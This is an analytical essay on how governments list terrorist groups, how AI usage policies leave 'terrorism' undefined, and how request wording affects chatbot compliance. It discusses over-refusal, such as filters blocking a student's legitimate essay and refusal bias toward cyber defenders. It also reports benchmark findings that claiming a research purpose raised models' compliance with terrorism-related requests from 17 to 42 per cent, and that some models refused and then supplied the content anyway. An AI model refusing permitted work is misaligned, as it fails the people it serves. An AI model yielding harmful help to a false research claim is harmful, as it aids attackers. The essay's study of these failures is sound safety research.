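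In the United States, the Secretary of State decides which groups are Foreign Terrorist Organizations. The Congressional Research Service (2024) gives three criteria: the group must be foreign, must engage in terrorism or retain the capability and intent to do so, and must threaten US nationals or national security, which includes foreign relations. A group can challenge its listing in a federal appeals court, but judges have declined to second-guess the finding that it threatens national security. The Secretary reviews each listing at least every five years and, according to the Congressional Research Service, must revoke it if the circumstances behind it have changed enough or if national security warrants it. The second ground allows the Secretary to remove a group for diplomatic reasons. The US government keeps a separate sanctions list of "Specially Designated Global Terrorists", and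 a group can be on one list without being on the other.

EU governments decide unanimously which groups to list as terrorist. They can list a group only if a competent authority, usually a court or prosecutor, in a member state or elsewhere has already made a decision against it. They review the list at least every six months, and listed groups can sue. An EU court annulled Hamas's listing in 2014 because the governments had relied on press and internet reports, but a higher court set that judgment aside in 2017.

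In the UK, the Home Secretary may ban, or "proscribe", a group that he or she believes is "concerned in terrorism", which includes promoting it. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the ban. *Proscribed terrorist groups or organisations* (2025), the government's guidance, says that the Home Secretary also considers the scale of the group's activities, the threat it poses to Britain and the need to support other countries. The Home Secretary has 90 days to decide an application for removal, and the applicant can appeal a refusal to a special commission. The guidance names four groups that had left the list by February 2025. One was the Iranian opposition group MEK, which came off the British list in 2008 after winning in court. It left the EU list in 2009 and the main American list in 2012.

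The table shows how much the results differ. The first three rows are as of the end of 2025, and the last row is as of autumn 2026.

| Group | UN | United States | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hezbollah | Not listed | Whole group, since 1997 | Armed wing only, since 2013 | Whole group, since 2019 |
| Hamas | Not listed | Whole group, since 1997 | Whole group, since 2003 | Whole group, since 2021 |
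| Afghan Taliban | Sanctions on members and associates | Sanctions list since 2002, but not a Foreign Terrorist Organization | UN sanctions only | UN sanctions only |
| Hayat Tahrir al-Sham | Removed February 2026 | Removed from the main list July 2025 and the sanctions list August 2026 | Followed the UN list | Removal order October 2025; off the sanctions list March 2026 |

Hezbollah has had members in Lebanon's parliament since 1992 and ministers in its cabinet since 2005. The United States and the United Kingdom list the whole organisation as terrorist, so under their lists a user who wants help summarising a Hezbollah legislator's health bill is asking about a listed organisation. The European Union lists only the armed wing, although Hezbollah does not formally divide itself that way.

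Chatbots differ in how they handle this disagreement. In April 2026 the Media Research Center, a conservative American advocacy group, asked seven of them whether Hezbollah is a terrorist group, yes or no. ChatGPT, Copilot, Grok, Meta AI and Perplexity said yes, while Claude and Gemini said it depends on whom one asks. The center criticised Claude and Gemini for refusing to identify a terrorist group, though their answer describes the lists accurately. The center asked each chatbot only one question, so the test is weak evidence of how any of them usually responds.

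### From listed group to government

Hayat Tahrir al-Sham (HTS) grew out of the Nusra Front, Al-Qaida's branch in Syria. Its leader, Ahmed al-Sharaa, announced a break with Al-Qaida in 2016. In December 2024 HTS and its allies overthrew Bashar al-Assad, and al-Sharaa became Syria's president while still under UN sanctions. Governments then removed the man and the group from their lists one at a time:

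- **8 July 2025:** The United States took HTS off its main list, according to ODNI's *FTO Logos and Emblems, as of July 2026* (2026), a chart from the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies.
- **21 October 2025:** The British government announced an order to lift its ban, in *UK removes Hay'at Tahrir al-Sham from terrorist organisation list*.
- **6 November 2025:** The Security Council removed al-Sharaa from its sanctions list by adopting an American resolution. China abstained.
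- **27 February 2026:** The UN committee removed HTS. Arab News' *In major policy shift on Syria, UN Security Council lifts sanctions* reports that the new Syrian authorities had asked for this.
- **2 March 2026:** Britain deleted the group from its separate sanctions list, as the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Sanctions Notice* (2026) records.
- **24 August 2026:** The United States removed HTS from its sanctions list and Syria from its list of state sponsors of terrorism, according to Willkie's *U.S. removes Syria from State Sponsor of Terrorism list* (2026).

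For more than a year, HTS was on one American terrorism list and off the other. Al-Sharaa had already announced the dissolution of the rebel groups, including HTS, in December 2024, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN Security Council lifts sanctions on Syria's HTS*.

The removals were partly based on conduct. US Secretary of State Marco Rubio cited Syria's operations against Islamic State and Al-Qaida. The British announcement mentioned closer engagement with the new government, migration and the destruction of chemical weapons. Meanwhile, the UN entry stayed the same. The UN Security Council's *Security Council ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Removes One Entry* (2026) reproduces the deleted text, which still said that the group "continues to carry out terrorist operations". Anyone relying on that description in January 2026 would have mistaken the Syrian government's former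 army for an insurgent group.

Before Assad fell, Haspeslagh concluded that listed groups seem never to escape that status "unless they become a state". HTS then took control of the Syrian state, and most of its listings ended within about fifteen months.

### Drug cartels on a terrorism list

The American list has also grown to include criminal organisations. President Trump ordered the change in January 2025, and on 20 February the State Department listed eight, among them the Sinaloa Cartel and the gangs MS-13 and Tren de Aragua. Canada listed seven of the eight the same day. The Congressional Research Service's *The Foreign Terrorist Organization (FTO) List* (2025) counted 76 groups that month. The ODNI chart records eighteen more additions between June 2025 and July 2026. The only removal its introduction mentions is HTS, which suggests that the cartels were still listed.

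Whether cartels are terrorists depends on how much motive matters. One of the American definitions described earlier requires "politically motivated" violence, and cartels mainly want money. But the listing law also accepts a second test, which covers acts such as assassination and hostage-taking. Its exception for "mere personal monetary gain" applies only to the use of weapons. Supporters of the listings can point out that cartels murder candidates and officials to control territory. Critics can answer that these killings protect a business, and that a label covering both Islamic State and a smuggling network is not very informative about either.

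### Palestine Action

Palestine Action is a British group that damages the property of companies it links to Israel's military, mainly the arms manufacturer Elbit Systems UK. Britain's ban on the group took effect on 5 July 2025, two weeks after activists sprayed paint on two military aircraft at an air base. The ban puts the group in the same legal category as Al-Qaida (Al-Monitor, *Fight over pro-Palestinian group ban heads to UK's highest court*, 2026).

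Huda Ammori, a co-founder of Palestine Action, challenged the group's ban. In February 2026 the High Court found the ban unlawful, partly because it interfered disproportionately with free speech and assembly, but it stayed in force during the government's appeal. In June the Court of Appeal reversed the ruling. The Supreme Court heard the case on 4 and 5 November and reserved judgment, according to The Jewish Chronicle's *Supreme Court defers verdict on Palestine Action ban appeal* (2026). The ban remains in force.

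The courts disagreed mainly about when a few terrorist acts justify banning a whole organisation. Serious damage to property can be terrorism under the UK's Terrorism Act. The summary of the Court of Appeal's judgment in *Huda Ammori v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026) identifies three such incidents, at factories and offices in Glasgow, Kent and Bristol. Ammori's lawyer told the Supreme Court that officials had assessed only those three, out of 385 actions in five years, as meeting the Act's definition.

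The High Court thought that the group's activities had not yet reached a scale that justified a ban. The Court of Appeal held that the Home Secretary could consider everything the group did, including acts that were not terrorism, and could give weight to the growing seriousness of its attacks. It also held that judges should give ministers considerable discretion on national security. It accepted that the ban would have a "chilling effect" on people who support the Palestinian cause but fear that the police will mistake them for supporters of the group.

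According to the Court of Appeal's judgment in *Ammori v SSHD* (2026), the police had arrested more than 3,000 people between the ban on Palestine Action and November, and more than 700 cases were pending in the criminal courts in June. Someone who holds up a placard supporting Palestine Action has damaged nothing, but commits an offence because the group named on it is banned.

### Legal duties that follow the name

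British law makes it a crime to invite support for a proscribed group, even purely moral support. It is also a crime to express an opinion that supports such a group while reckless about whether the audience will be encouraged to support it. Both offences carry up to 14 years in prison. Neither applies to a group that is only under an asset freeze, so it matters which British list a group is on.

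American law allows more expression of opinion but less practical help. It punishes anyone who knowingly gives a Foreign Terrorist Organization "material support", which includes money, services, training and expert advice. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the government could prosecute the plaintiffs if they taught the Kurdistan Workers' Party, a listed group, to settle disputes peacefully and petition the UN, as they wanted to do. Knowing that the group was listed or engaged in terrorism would be enough, even if they did not intend any violence. The majority reasoned that peaceful help frees a group's resources for other uses and lends it legitimacy. But it also said that the law does not cover independent advocacy, meaning praise for a group by someone who is not working under its direction or in coordination with it.

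The United States and Britain can therefore reach opposite results. An American who independently writes an essay praising a listed group does not commit a material-support offence, but a British writer could be prosecuted for the same essay. The British guidance says the law on meetings is meant to allow "genuinely benign" ones, such as a private meeting to encourage a banned group to join a peace process, but *Humanitarian Law Project* suggests that Americans who train a listed group for such a process are taking a serious risk.

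Sanctions law also generally bars American companies from providing goods or services to anyone on the sanctions list without a licence, and the government can impose civil penalties even if a company did not know whom it was serving. An AI company that sold a subscription to a listed cartel would have a clear legal problem, whether the cartel used the chatbot for extortion letters or for payroll.

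The law is much less clear about individual answers. A chatbot that corrects a listed group's press release may be providing a "service" or "expert advice", but the material-support statute requires knowledge, and it is hard to say what a company knows when software answers an anonymous user. *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) offers providers some reassurance, because the Supreme Court unanimously held that social media companies had not aided an Islamic State attack merely by letting the group use services open to everyone. However, that was a civil claim about a particular attack, and the companies had hosted text that others wrote, whereas a chatbot writes the text itself.

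This uncertainty gives a provider a reason to refuse more than the law requires. For example, a history student's essay on the Kurdistan Workers' Party breaks no American law, but a filter that blocks the group's name would block it too.

### One request, two countries and an old model

Suppose a Syrian doctor asks a chatbot to correct the grammar in an article thanking HTS for keeping a children's clinic open in 2023. The doctor has no connection with the group. The provider's rule is "do not help praise any group on the national terrorist list". Whether the chatbot may help depends on which country's list the provider means and on the date.

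| Basis for the decision | 1 September 2025 | 1 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UK list of proscribed groups | Decline | Help |
| US list of Foreign Terrorist Organizations | Help | Help |
| US sanctions list | Decline | Help |
| Model trained in 2024, with no current list | Probably decline | Probably decline |

The article, the clinic and everything HTS did in 2023 are the same in every cell. American material-support law would not have covered the article on either date, because the doctor wrote it independently. In Britain, publishing it in September 2025 could have been risky, so a provider there had a legal reason for its caution.

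The last row is a prediction, since models differ in how strongly they associate a name with a category. The reason to expect it is that a model trained in 2024 would have learned from a decade of articles that call HTS a terrorist group, and from none about its removal. Even a newer model would have been trained on far more text from before the change than after it. In the British case, the 2024 model would have followed the rule in 2025 by luck and broken it a year later.

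Outdated training can also make a model too permissive. A model trained before July 2025 would treat Palestine Action as a protest group that damages factories. If a user in London asked it for a leaflet inviting people to support the group, it might write one without warning that distributing it could be a crime.

Developers can reduce both errors by giving the system a current list with each request, which is easier with a guard model that reads a written policy than with one that learned from labelled examples. They would still have to choose which country's list to use, and matching names is difficult. The UN entry for HTS included more than a dozen other names and spellings. According to the British guidance, Arabic names have no standard spelling in Latin letters, and prosecutors can treat a group under an unlisted name as the banned one if it is the same organisation in practice.

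The lists also keep changing. The UN's Al-Qaida committee removed three entries on 24 October 2026 and amended three more two days later, according to notices reproduced in Mr. Sanctions' *October 26, 2026* (2026). A developer that updates its list once a year would miss such changes for months.

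## What do AI usage policies say, and what does the legal stalemate imply for writing them?

Five leading American AI developers forbid help with terrorism. None defines terrorism in the clause that forbids it, and none ties the term to a government's list. The table compares the clauses in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), a policy that Meta (2026) wrote for developers of apps for its AI glasses, and SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026). SpaceXSI, formerly xAI, makes the Grok chatbot. The date for Anthropic's policy comes from ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms.

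| Policy | Wording on terrorism, extremism and hate | Definition or list | Acts forbidden separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, effective 20 November 2026 | "terrorism or violence, including hate-based violence" | Neither | Threats; developing or using weapons; destroying other people's property |
| Anthropic, effective 12 November 2026 | Inciting, facilitating or promoting "violent extremism, terrorism, or hateful behavior"; "material support" for groups or people associated with them | Neither | Any act of violence or intimidation; work on weapons; interfering with military bases; discrimination on listed grounds |
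| Google, last modified 17 December 2024 | Content that facilitates "violent extremism or terrorism", or hatred or hate speech | Neither | Violence and inciting it; harassment |
| Meta, last updated 22 September 2026 | "Violence or terrorism", as an example of unlawful activity | Neither, and no mention of whose law applies | Military, warfare and espionage activities; content that incites violence |
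| SpaceXSI, effective 14 August 2026 | "pro-terrorist activities", as an example of critically harming human life; nothing on extremism or hate | Neither | Critically harming human life; destroying property; developing weapons of mass destruction |

Meta's *Acceptable Use Policy* for its Llama 3 models and Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* contain the same phrase about violence or terrorism.

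The policies differ more on hate than on terrorism. Google forbids content that facilitates hate speech, while OpenAI mentions only hate-based violence. An essay that insults a religion could therefore break Google's policy, but would break OpenAI's only if it also amounted to something like harassment. Anthropic comes closest to describing acts, because it forbids discrimination on grounds such as race, religion, caste and disability, but it doesn't explain what else "hateful behavior" includes.

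Developers also have a shared vocabulary for safety tests. AILuminate, a benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons, sorts hazards into twelve categories. One is hate, which covers demeaning people because of characteristics such as race or religion, but it has no category for terrorism or extremism. AILuminate puts terrorism under violent crimes, together with acts such as murder, so nobody has to decide whether a killing was terrorism. But what counts as a crime still depends on whose law applies, and in the earlier example of an armed group fighting a military government, that government makes the law.

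### Where the word "terrorism" makes a difference

If a user wants help planning an attack, it hardly matters whether the attack is called terrorism, because these policies forbid help with violence anyway. Anthropic forbids facilitating "any act of violence or intimidation" against people or property, as well as interfering with military bases. The armed group's fundraising appeal would help pay for attacks on barracks. Read literally, both Anthropic's policy and OpenAI's ban on "terrorism or violence" rule out correcting the appeal, even if those attacks are not terrorism.

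Read literally, the rule would also forbid much that developers presumably mean to allow. A recruitment leaflet for the Norwegian army promotes a willingness to use violence, and so does a speech asking parliament to send artillery to an ally. Whoever applies the rule has to decide which violence counts, and this reopens the dispute over state forces that has held up the UN's draft convention.

Developers handle part of this dispute by contract. OpenAI forbids national security uses "without our review and approval" and can grant exceptions to particular partners. Anthropic may adjust its restrictions in contracts with certain government customers. A government's army can therefore apply for permission, but a rebel army has no comparable route. This resembles the draft convention's exemption for state forces, except that a company chooses which governments benefit. Meta's Llama 3 policy is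 more even-handed on its face because it forbids military and warfare uses without distinguishing governments from rebels.

The label matters most when the help itself is peaceful. Correcting the grammar of an article about a children's clinic is ordinary editing unless someone classifies the article as promoting terrorism. The same is true of editing a press release, a biography or a payroll spreadsheet.

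Anthropic's clause on "material support" can be read very broadly. American criminal law punishes such support for groups on an official list, so a lawyer can look up whether a group is covered. Anthropic uses the legal phrase without the list, and applies it to any organisation or individual "associated with" violent extremism, terrorism or hateful behavior. Someone who once posted racist abuse is arguably associated with hateful behavior. Anthropic surely does not want Claude to refuse to help that person write a job application, but nothing in the clause rules out this reading, so the people who train and monitor the model have to set the limit.

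SpaceXSI's wording is ambiguous in a different way. If "pro-terrorist activities" is only an example of harming human life, a leaflet praising a listed group's schools is allowed. If the phrase extends the rule beyond such harm, the leaflet may be forbidden, since "pro-" suggests that sympathy is enough. SpaceXSI also bans content that is illegal in "the relevant jurisdiction", presumably the user's. A leaflet inviting support for Palestine Action would then break the policy in Britain, where the group is banned, but probably not in the United States.

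### Undefined categories in tests and refusals

The wording of a usage policy can also affect training. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) reports that many developers describe training from human feedback as a way to make models less likely to violate these policies. Meta's technical report on Llama 2, for instance, listed terrorism among the risks this training was meant to reduce, in terms that closely matched the model's usage policy.

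Developers also leave categories undefined when they test their trained models. In *Closing the Gap*, Heath (2026) examined system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model and its safety tests. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 listed extremism among the categories of disallowed content it tested. Anthropic's cards for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 mentioned extremism as a scenario for red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Neither company's cards defined extremism. Google's card for Gemini 3.5 Flash contained no similar language.

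The gap is wider for OpenAI, whose current usage policy does not contain the word "extremism". A reader of the system card cannot tell which published rules the test was checking. Readers also cannot compare the two companies' results, because one company might count a request to defend a banned separatist party as extremism while the other counts only requests that call for violence. A higher refusal rate might then reflect a broader category instead of a safer model.

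Heath, who works as a red teamer for both OpenAI and Anthropic, instead wants developers to treat terrorism and violent extremism as a separate risk area, with regular tests and a shared channel for intelligence about misuse. None of the main risk frameworks from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind does this, although OpenAI's mentions terrorists as people who might seek chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. More testing would be useful, but it would also make the lack of an agreed definition matter more, because developers would be publishing more numbers about a category that each can define differently.

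Regulators have not given developers a definition to adopt. According to Heath, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not list terrorist use as a separate risk, and the risk framework from the US standards agency NIST does not mention terrorism. The UN's counter-terrorism office has published a guide to AI and violent extremism, but it is voluntary and written for people who work on prevention, not for developers.

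The reasons models give for refusing do not always appear in the policies. In *Terrorist Financing in the Age of Large Language Models*, a briefing for the British defence think tank RUSI, Blazakis (2026) compared the rules of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, then asked each company's chatbot for fundraising material for Hamas. All three refused. Claude and ChatGPT called Hamas a "designated" group, and Gemini added that the United States, the European Union and several other countries had listed it. Yet none of the three companies' current usage policies mentions designation.

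The test consisted of one request about one group, and the reason a model gives for refusing may not be the real cause. Still, the answers suggest that these models had learned to treat official listing as relevant, whether from unpublished company guidelines or from ordinary news text. If so, a user who reads only the usage policy would not know that a listing matters, or which country's listing does.

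Blazakis found that the companies' written policies differ in how specifically they refer to the law. OpenAI uses broad categories, while Anthropic combines general terms with a detailed usage policy. Blazakis rates Google's framework as the most detailed and says it cites American laws on money laundering and sanctions. Google's prohibited use policy cites none of those laws, so that description must come from another document. Anyone who wants to know a chatbot's rules therefore has difficulty establishing which text governs it.

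### No neutral definition to copy

Filling the gap by copying an authoritative definition of terrorism would put the company on one side of an argument among its own users. The British and Canadian definitions, for instance, lead to opposite conclusions about the earlier example of rebels who bomb a barracks in wartime.

Some definitions of terrorism are less contested than others. Almost all governments accept that deliberately killing civilians to frighten a population is terrorism when a private group does it in peacetime. A company could take its definition from the general clause of the Terrorist Financing Convention, which most states have joined, and cover attacks on soldiers under its general rule on violence. Some governments would object even to this, as Egypt, Jordan and Syria did when they joined the treaty, but the company would disagree with far fewer governments than if it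 adopted the British definition.

### What comes with a borrowed list

A government list is easier to apply than a definition, but it reflects that government's foreign policy. The American criteria include a threat to American interests, so a company that adopts the American list will treat two groups with similar records differently if only one threatens those interests. Its treatment of groups will also change when American diplomacy changes.

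Meta's *Dangerous Organizations and Individuals* policy for its social networks covers groups on the American terrorism lists as well as groups the company designates itself. The Intercept published a leaked copy of Meta's own list in 2021. Experts who reviewed it thought it reflected American political concerns and foreign policy, although most people subject to the rules live outside the United States.

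Companies have good reason to use official lists to decide who may be a customer, since sanctions law restricts whom they may serve regardless of their usage policies. ConductAtlas records that Meta's terms for developers who connect to its models, as updated in August 2026, require compliance with American, EU, British and UN sanctions. Where these lists disagree, a customer has to satisfy the strictest. For example, the EU's narrower listing of Hezbollah does not protect a customer, because the American list covers the whole group.

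The case for using a sanctions list is much weaker when deciding which topics a model may discuss or which texts it may edit. The list identifies people a company should not do business with. It gives no guidance on how to treat a student, a journalist or a relative who writes about them. To apply the list to content as well, a company would need a separate rule on which kinds of help to a user count as help to the group.

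### How far the treaty analogy goes

Governments agreed on treaties against hijacking, hostage-taking and bombing without agreeing on what terrorism is. A company could likewise forbid help with those acts, and its supporters and critics could mostly apply the rule the same way.

The failure of the UN negotiations is not evidence that a company cannot define terrorism. A treaty binds only states that consent to it, so a single disputed phrase can keep governments from joining. A company can write a definition without its users' agreement, and people who dislike it can use another product.

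The negotiators were also arguing about duties that a chatbot does not have, such as the duty to extradite or prosecute suspects. A chatbot's refusal to correct a leaflet does not put anyone in prison, so a government that could never accept the treaty duty might care very little about the refusal. But the negotiators also disagreed over whether the world would call their allies terrorists. That dispute applies to chatbots too, because a popular chatbot uses the word in front of a very large audience.

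Criminal law has a further reason to be precise. It must give fair notice, meaning people should be able to find out in advance what could send them to prison. A refusal does a user much less harm than prison, and the user can rephrase the request or go elsewhere. On this view, a usage policy can be vaguer than a criminal statute.

That is a reasonable defence of vague rules for refusals, but not for everything a company does under its policy. Under Anthropic's policy, a blocked answer does not by itself mean that a user has broken the rules. But the company may also suspend or terminate an account, which could be serious for a business or newspaper that depends on the model. OpenAI lets users appeal against enforcement, but an appeal is of limited use without a definition, because a user accused of supporting terrorism can dispute the facts but has no text to cite when arguing that those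 facts are not terrorism. The case for a published definition gets stronger as the penalty gets more severe.

The act-specific treaties did not remove every political question either. The Terrorist Bombings Convention describes its offence without using the word "terrorism", but governments still added exemptions for armed forces. A company that forbids help with bombing would soon face the same issue when an air force asked for help with planning. A court also usually judges an act afterwards, with evidence and witnesses, while a chatbot has to judge a request beforehand, with only the user's account of its purpose. Models may therefore disagree even about acts that prosecutors agree on.

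### What a company can settle by definition

Meta's policy for its social networks is an example of a company stipulating a meaning, which is to say that it announces how it will use a word without asking whether others use it in the same way. Meta classifies a non-state actor as terrorist if four conditions hold:

- It carries out, advocates or substantially supports planned violence.
- The violence kills or seriously harms civilians, or other people who are not fighting in an armed conflict, or is an attempt to do so. Serious damage to property also counts if it is linked to such harm.
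- The aim is to coerce, intimidate or influence a population, a government or an international organisation.
- The violence serves a political, religious or ideological goal.

Under these conditions, the armed group that attacks only barracks and army convoys is not terrorist, because its victims are soldiers in a war. Meta has a separate class for such groups, "Violent Non-State Actors", with somewhat lighter restrictions. Meta would still remove the fundraising appeal, because it forbids material support for both classes. But it would allow some things that it forbids for terrorist groups, such as passing on the group's official statements, as long as the post did not glorify the group's violence.

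So two moderators who have read the definition no longer need to argue about what "terrorism" means. They may still disagree about the facts, such as whether the group meant to hit a bus it destroyed near a checkpoint, but evidence could settle that.

Users may not accept the definition. A soldier's bereaved family may be insulted that Meta does not call the bombers terrorists, while the rebels' supporters may object that Meta restricts a resistance movement at all. Both can also point out that the definition covers only non-state actors, so an army that bombs a village to terrify its inhabitants can never be terrorist under it. Cuba and Nicaragua raised the same complaint about the draft convention. Similarly, the organisers of Gallie's imaginary bowling championship could introduce a scoring system and announce a winner, but supporters of a team that bowls with spin would not have to agree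 that the winner plays the game best.

Acceptance of a company's definitions matters commercially as well as morally, because governments can put pressure on companies whose definitions they reject. Heath notes that Sri Lanka and Russia have restricted access to major technology platforms over alleged misinformation about terrorist attacks or alleged support for terrorism. A company that sets its own definition may have to defend it in each country where it operates, or use different definitions in different places.

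Stipulating a definition also works badly when a company combines it with a borrowed list. Meta counts every group on the American list of Foreign Terrorist Organizations as terrorist. A drug cartel on that list may have no political, religious or ideological goal, so it would fail the fourth condition of Meta's definition but still count as terrorist. This makes little practical difference, because Meta restricts criminal organisations just as severely, but readers can no longer tell from the written definition which groups Meta counts as terrorist.

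A company also gains little by replacing one disputed word with another. In 2023 Meta replaced its ban on "praise" of dangerous groups with a ban on "glorification". A critic told The Intercept (2023) that the change did little about the vagueness of either word. Meta defines glorification to include "legitimizing" violence by claiming that it has a moral or political justification. A moderator who reads an essay on whether colonised peoples may take up arms still has to decide whether the essay explains such a claim or makes it.

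### The case for leaving the words open

Developers have legitimate reasons to leave "terrorism" undefined. The most practical is that a definition can leave out some attacks. A developer whose policy was as specific as the Terrorist Bombings Convention would have had to rewrite it after the truck attack in Nice, whereas the word "terrorism" alone already covered the attack.

A published definition may also help people evade a rule. Someone who knows that only attacks on civilians count can describe the targets of a planned attack as soldiers. Similarly, Meta explains in *Our Approach To Dangerous Organizations and Individuals* that it keeps its list of designated groups secret to prevent those groups from circumventing its enforcement.

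Open wording also leaves room for sensible exceptions. Google can make exceptions to its rules for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or where the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm. A historian who wants to analyse an Islamic State speech is better off under a flexible rule than under a precise one that has no exception for historians. Most cases don't require a definition anyway. Competent readers agree that a request to plan a massacre at a concert involves terrorism, and disputed cases are probably a small share of what chatbots receive.

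Opponents of open wording reply that somebody always decides what a term means, and that leaving it undefined hides who does. When a policy does not define a term, annotators and the models that judge answers decide what it covers, and the studies described earlier give little reason to expect either to be consistent. Users cannot predict the result by reading the policy, and even the developer may not know what meaning its model has learned.

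Google's revision of its *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* illustrates the problem. An earlier version banned "promoting or generating violent extremism or terrorist content". The present version bans generating or distributing content that "facilitates" violent extremism or terrorism. Read literally, the old rule could forbid a model from writing sample propaganda for a class on how to recognise it, because that would be generating terrorist content. The new rule would forbid the sample only if it helped someone commit or spread terrorism.

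This looks like a substantial narrowing. Yet Google's *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* says the update did not "change how we enforce" the company's policies. Google may always have read the old rule narrowly, in which case teachers who took it literally avoided uses that were allowed. Or Google may be reading the new rule as broadly as the old one. Users cannot tell which. The company also promised clear examples of unacceptable conduct. The new text gives examples for its rules on illegal substances and personal data, but none for terrorism.

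Loopholes in a definition of terrorism are less serious than they first appear, because the definition would not be the only rule. A user who avoids it by describing the targets as soldiers would still be asking for help with violence, which is banned. In *Our commitment to community safety*, OpenAI says it will act when it detects attempts to use its tools to "plan or carry out violence". It can do this without deciding whether the violence is terrorism. Open wording therefore adds little protection against violent requests. It mainly affects peaceful ones, such as the article about the clinic or the banned group's press release, which are also the requests informed people disagree about most.

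Flexibility is a stronger argument, but a developer can keep much of it while defining the central cases. The developer could state that terrorism includes deliberate attacks on civilians for political ends, specify whether attacks on soldiers in wartime count, and reserve the right to decide about new kinds of attack. Some unpredictability would remain, but users would know the policy's answer to the question that has divided governments for decades.

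A company could publish such a definition without publishing everything else. Meta makes its definition of terrorism public but keeps its list of groups secret. Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute in New York, told The Intercept that this secrecy puts users in "a near-impossible position", because Meta forbids certain posts about dangerous groups without revealing which groups it means. Meta's reason for secrecy, though, applies much more strongly to the names than to the definition. An armed group that learns it is on the list can rename its accounts, but learning that killing civilians counts as terrorism would not help it.

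## How much does rewording a request change whether a model complies?

Researchers measure the effect of wording by sending a model several versions of a request and comparing the answers. In a 2026 test of 27 models, compliance with terrorism-related requests was 17 per cent when the user admitted a harmful purpose and 42 per cent when the user claimed to be doing research. Studies of other sensitive subjects also found large effects, but most of them changed several things at once, so not all of their results show that models react to labels.

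### Purpose, words and task

A user who wants a chatbot to correct the armed group's fundraising appeal could reword the request in three ways:

- Change the stated purpose. The user could claim to be studying how armed groups raise money, or admit to wanting the group to buy more rifles. The model has the same text to correct either way.
- Change the alarming words, meaning words that often occur in harmful requests. The user could call the authors of the appeal "terrorists", "militants" or just "the group". A label swap is a change of this kind.
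- Change the task. The user could ask what such appeals usually contain instead of asking for a correction. The topic stays the same, but the model has to produce something different.

To test whether a model's answer depends on labels, a researcher has to change the wording but keep the task and purpose the same. A different task can justify a different answer, and so can a different purpose if it reveals something about the user.

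Changing the wording of a request is easy to confuse with changing its stated purpose. Users who say they are terrorists planning a massacre have both used an alarming word and stated a purpose. To find out which of the two a model reacts to, a researcher would need four versions of the request: one with both the word and the plan, one with only the word, one with only the plan, and one with neither. For instance, a student who mentions an essay on terrorist groups uses the word without the plan.

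### A harmful purpose and a research purpose

In July 2026 Tech Against Terrorism, a London non-profit, published the pilot of its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark, which tests whether models will assist terrorists. Its researchers put single questions in English to 27 models and collected nearly 2,500 answers. The questions were presented with an intention to cause harm, with no particular purpose, or as research. *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026) reports that presenting an identical request as research raised compliance from 17 to 42 per cent.

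That is a difference of 25 percentage points, or an odds ratio of about 3.5.

If each purpose accounted for a third of the answers, the 95 per cent interval for the odds ratio would be about 2.8 to 4.4. The real uncertainty is larger, because that calculation treats every answer as independent. The 27 models gave nearly 2,500 answers, or about 90 each, which is roughly 30 different requests with three purposes each. A few unusual requests could therefore shift the result for every model at once. The pilot also covered only 26 of the 151 kinds of misuse the organisation has identified.

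The two averages show only that between 25 and 59 per cent of the requests had different outcomes under the two purposes. The share would be 59 per cent if models never complied with the same request under both.

The choice of models also affects the size of the gap. Two of the 27 were modified open models that refuse almost nothing, and they complied with 89 and 100 per cent of requests. If the published rates include those two, the other 25 complied with roughly 11 per cent of requests with a harmful purpose and 38 per cent with a research purpose, an odds ratio of about 5.

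A more serious gap in the evidence is that the press release does not give the compliance rate for requests with no particular purpose. Without that rate, the comparison has two possible explanations. Models might comply with about 40 per cent of these requests by default and less often when a user admits to planning harm, or they might comply with about 17 per cent by default and more often when a user claims to be a researcher. The second would worry developers much more, because anyone can claim to be a researcher.

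The German broadcaster DW reports in *Could AI help al-Qaida and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026) that 32 per cent of all requests produced usable information, which allows a rough estimate of the missing rate. If "usable information" means the same as compliance, and the three purposes were equally common, the missing rate would be 37 per cent, and most of the gap would come from caution about admitted harm. But this estimate is fragile, because if overall compliance was 28 per cent instead, the missing rate would be 25 per cent, and most of the gap would come from the research claim.

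DW compares the 42 per cent for research requests with the 32 per cent for all requests. This understates the effect of the stated purpose, because the 32 per cent figure also includes the research requests.

The subject of the request seems to have mattered even more than the purpose. Tech Against Terrorism found that models refused about 80 per cent of requests about explosives, but only about a third of those about edged weapons, improvised chemical weapons or acquiring firearms, though it considers all of these requests harmful. One plausible reason is that developers train models most heavily on the dangers they expect users to ask about.

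Models fully refused 57 per cent of the requests. In another 15 per cent, they began with a refusal but then supplied the content, so a researcher who read only the opening sentence would record a refusal rate of 72 per cent. Similarly, a rewording that makes a model's answer sound more cautious may not make the answer less useful to an attacker.

In October 2026 the organisation released results for more than 130 models and hundreds of requests. Three in five models failed, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*. A model fails if it gives even one complete and specific answer about a mass-casualty subject, or if it scores below 90 out of 100. A model that refuses 299 of 300 dangerous requests can therefore still fail, so the failure rate can't be compared with the pilot's compliance rates.

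CBS News reports that some of the October requests began by declaring that the user was a terrorist who intended mass harm. That wording combines the label with the purpose, so a model could be refusing because of either. The summary in The Express Tribune's *3 in 5 AI models fail terrorism safety tests* (2026) does not break the results down by stated purpose, so readers cannot tell from it whether the gap found in the pilot has grown or shrunk.

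### Alarming words in legitimate requests

Cybersecurity is a better test of alarming words, because people who defend computer systems need the same vocabulary as those who attack them. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 exchanges from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, an American contest in which student teams protect live systems against professional attackers. It covered three 2024 models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B.

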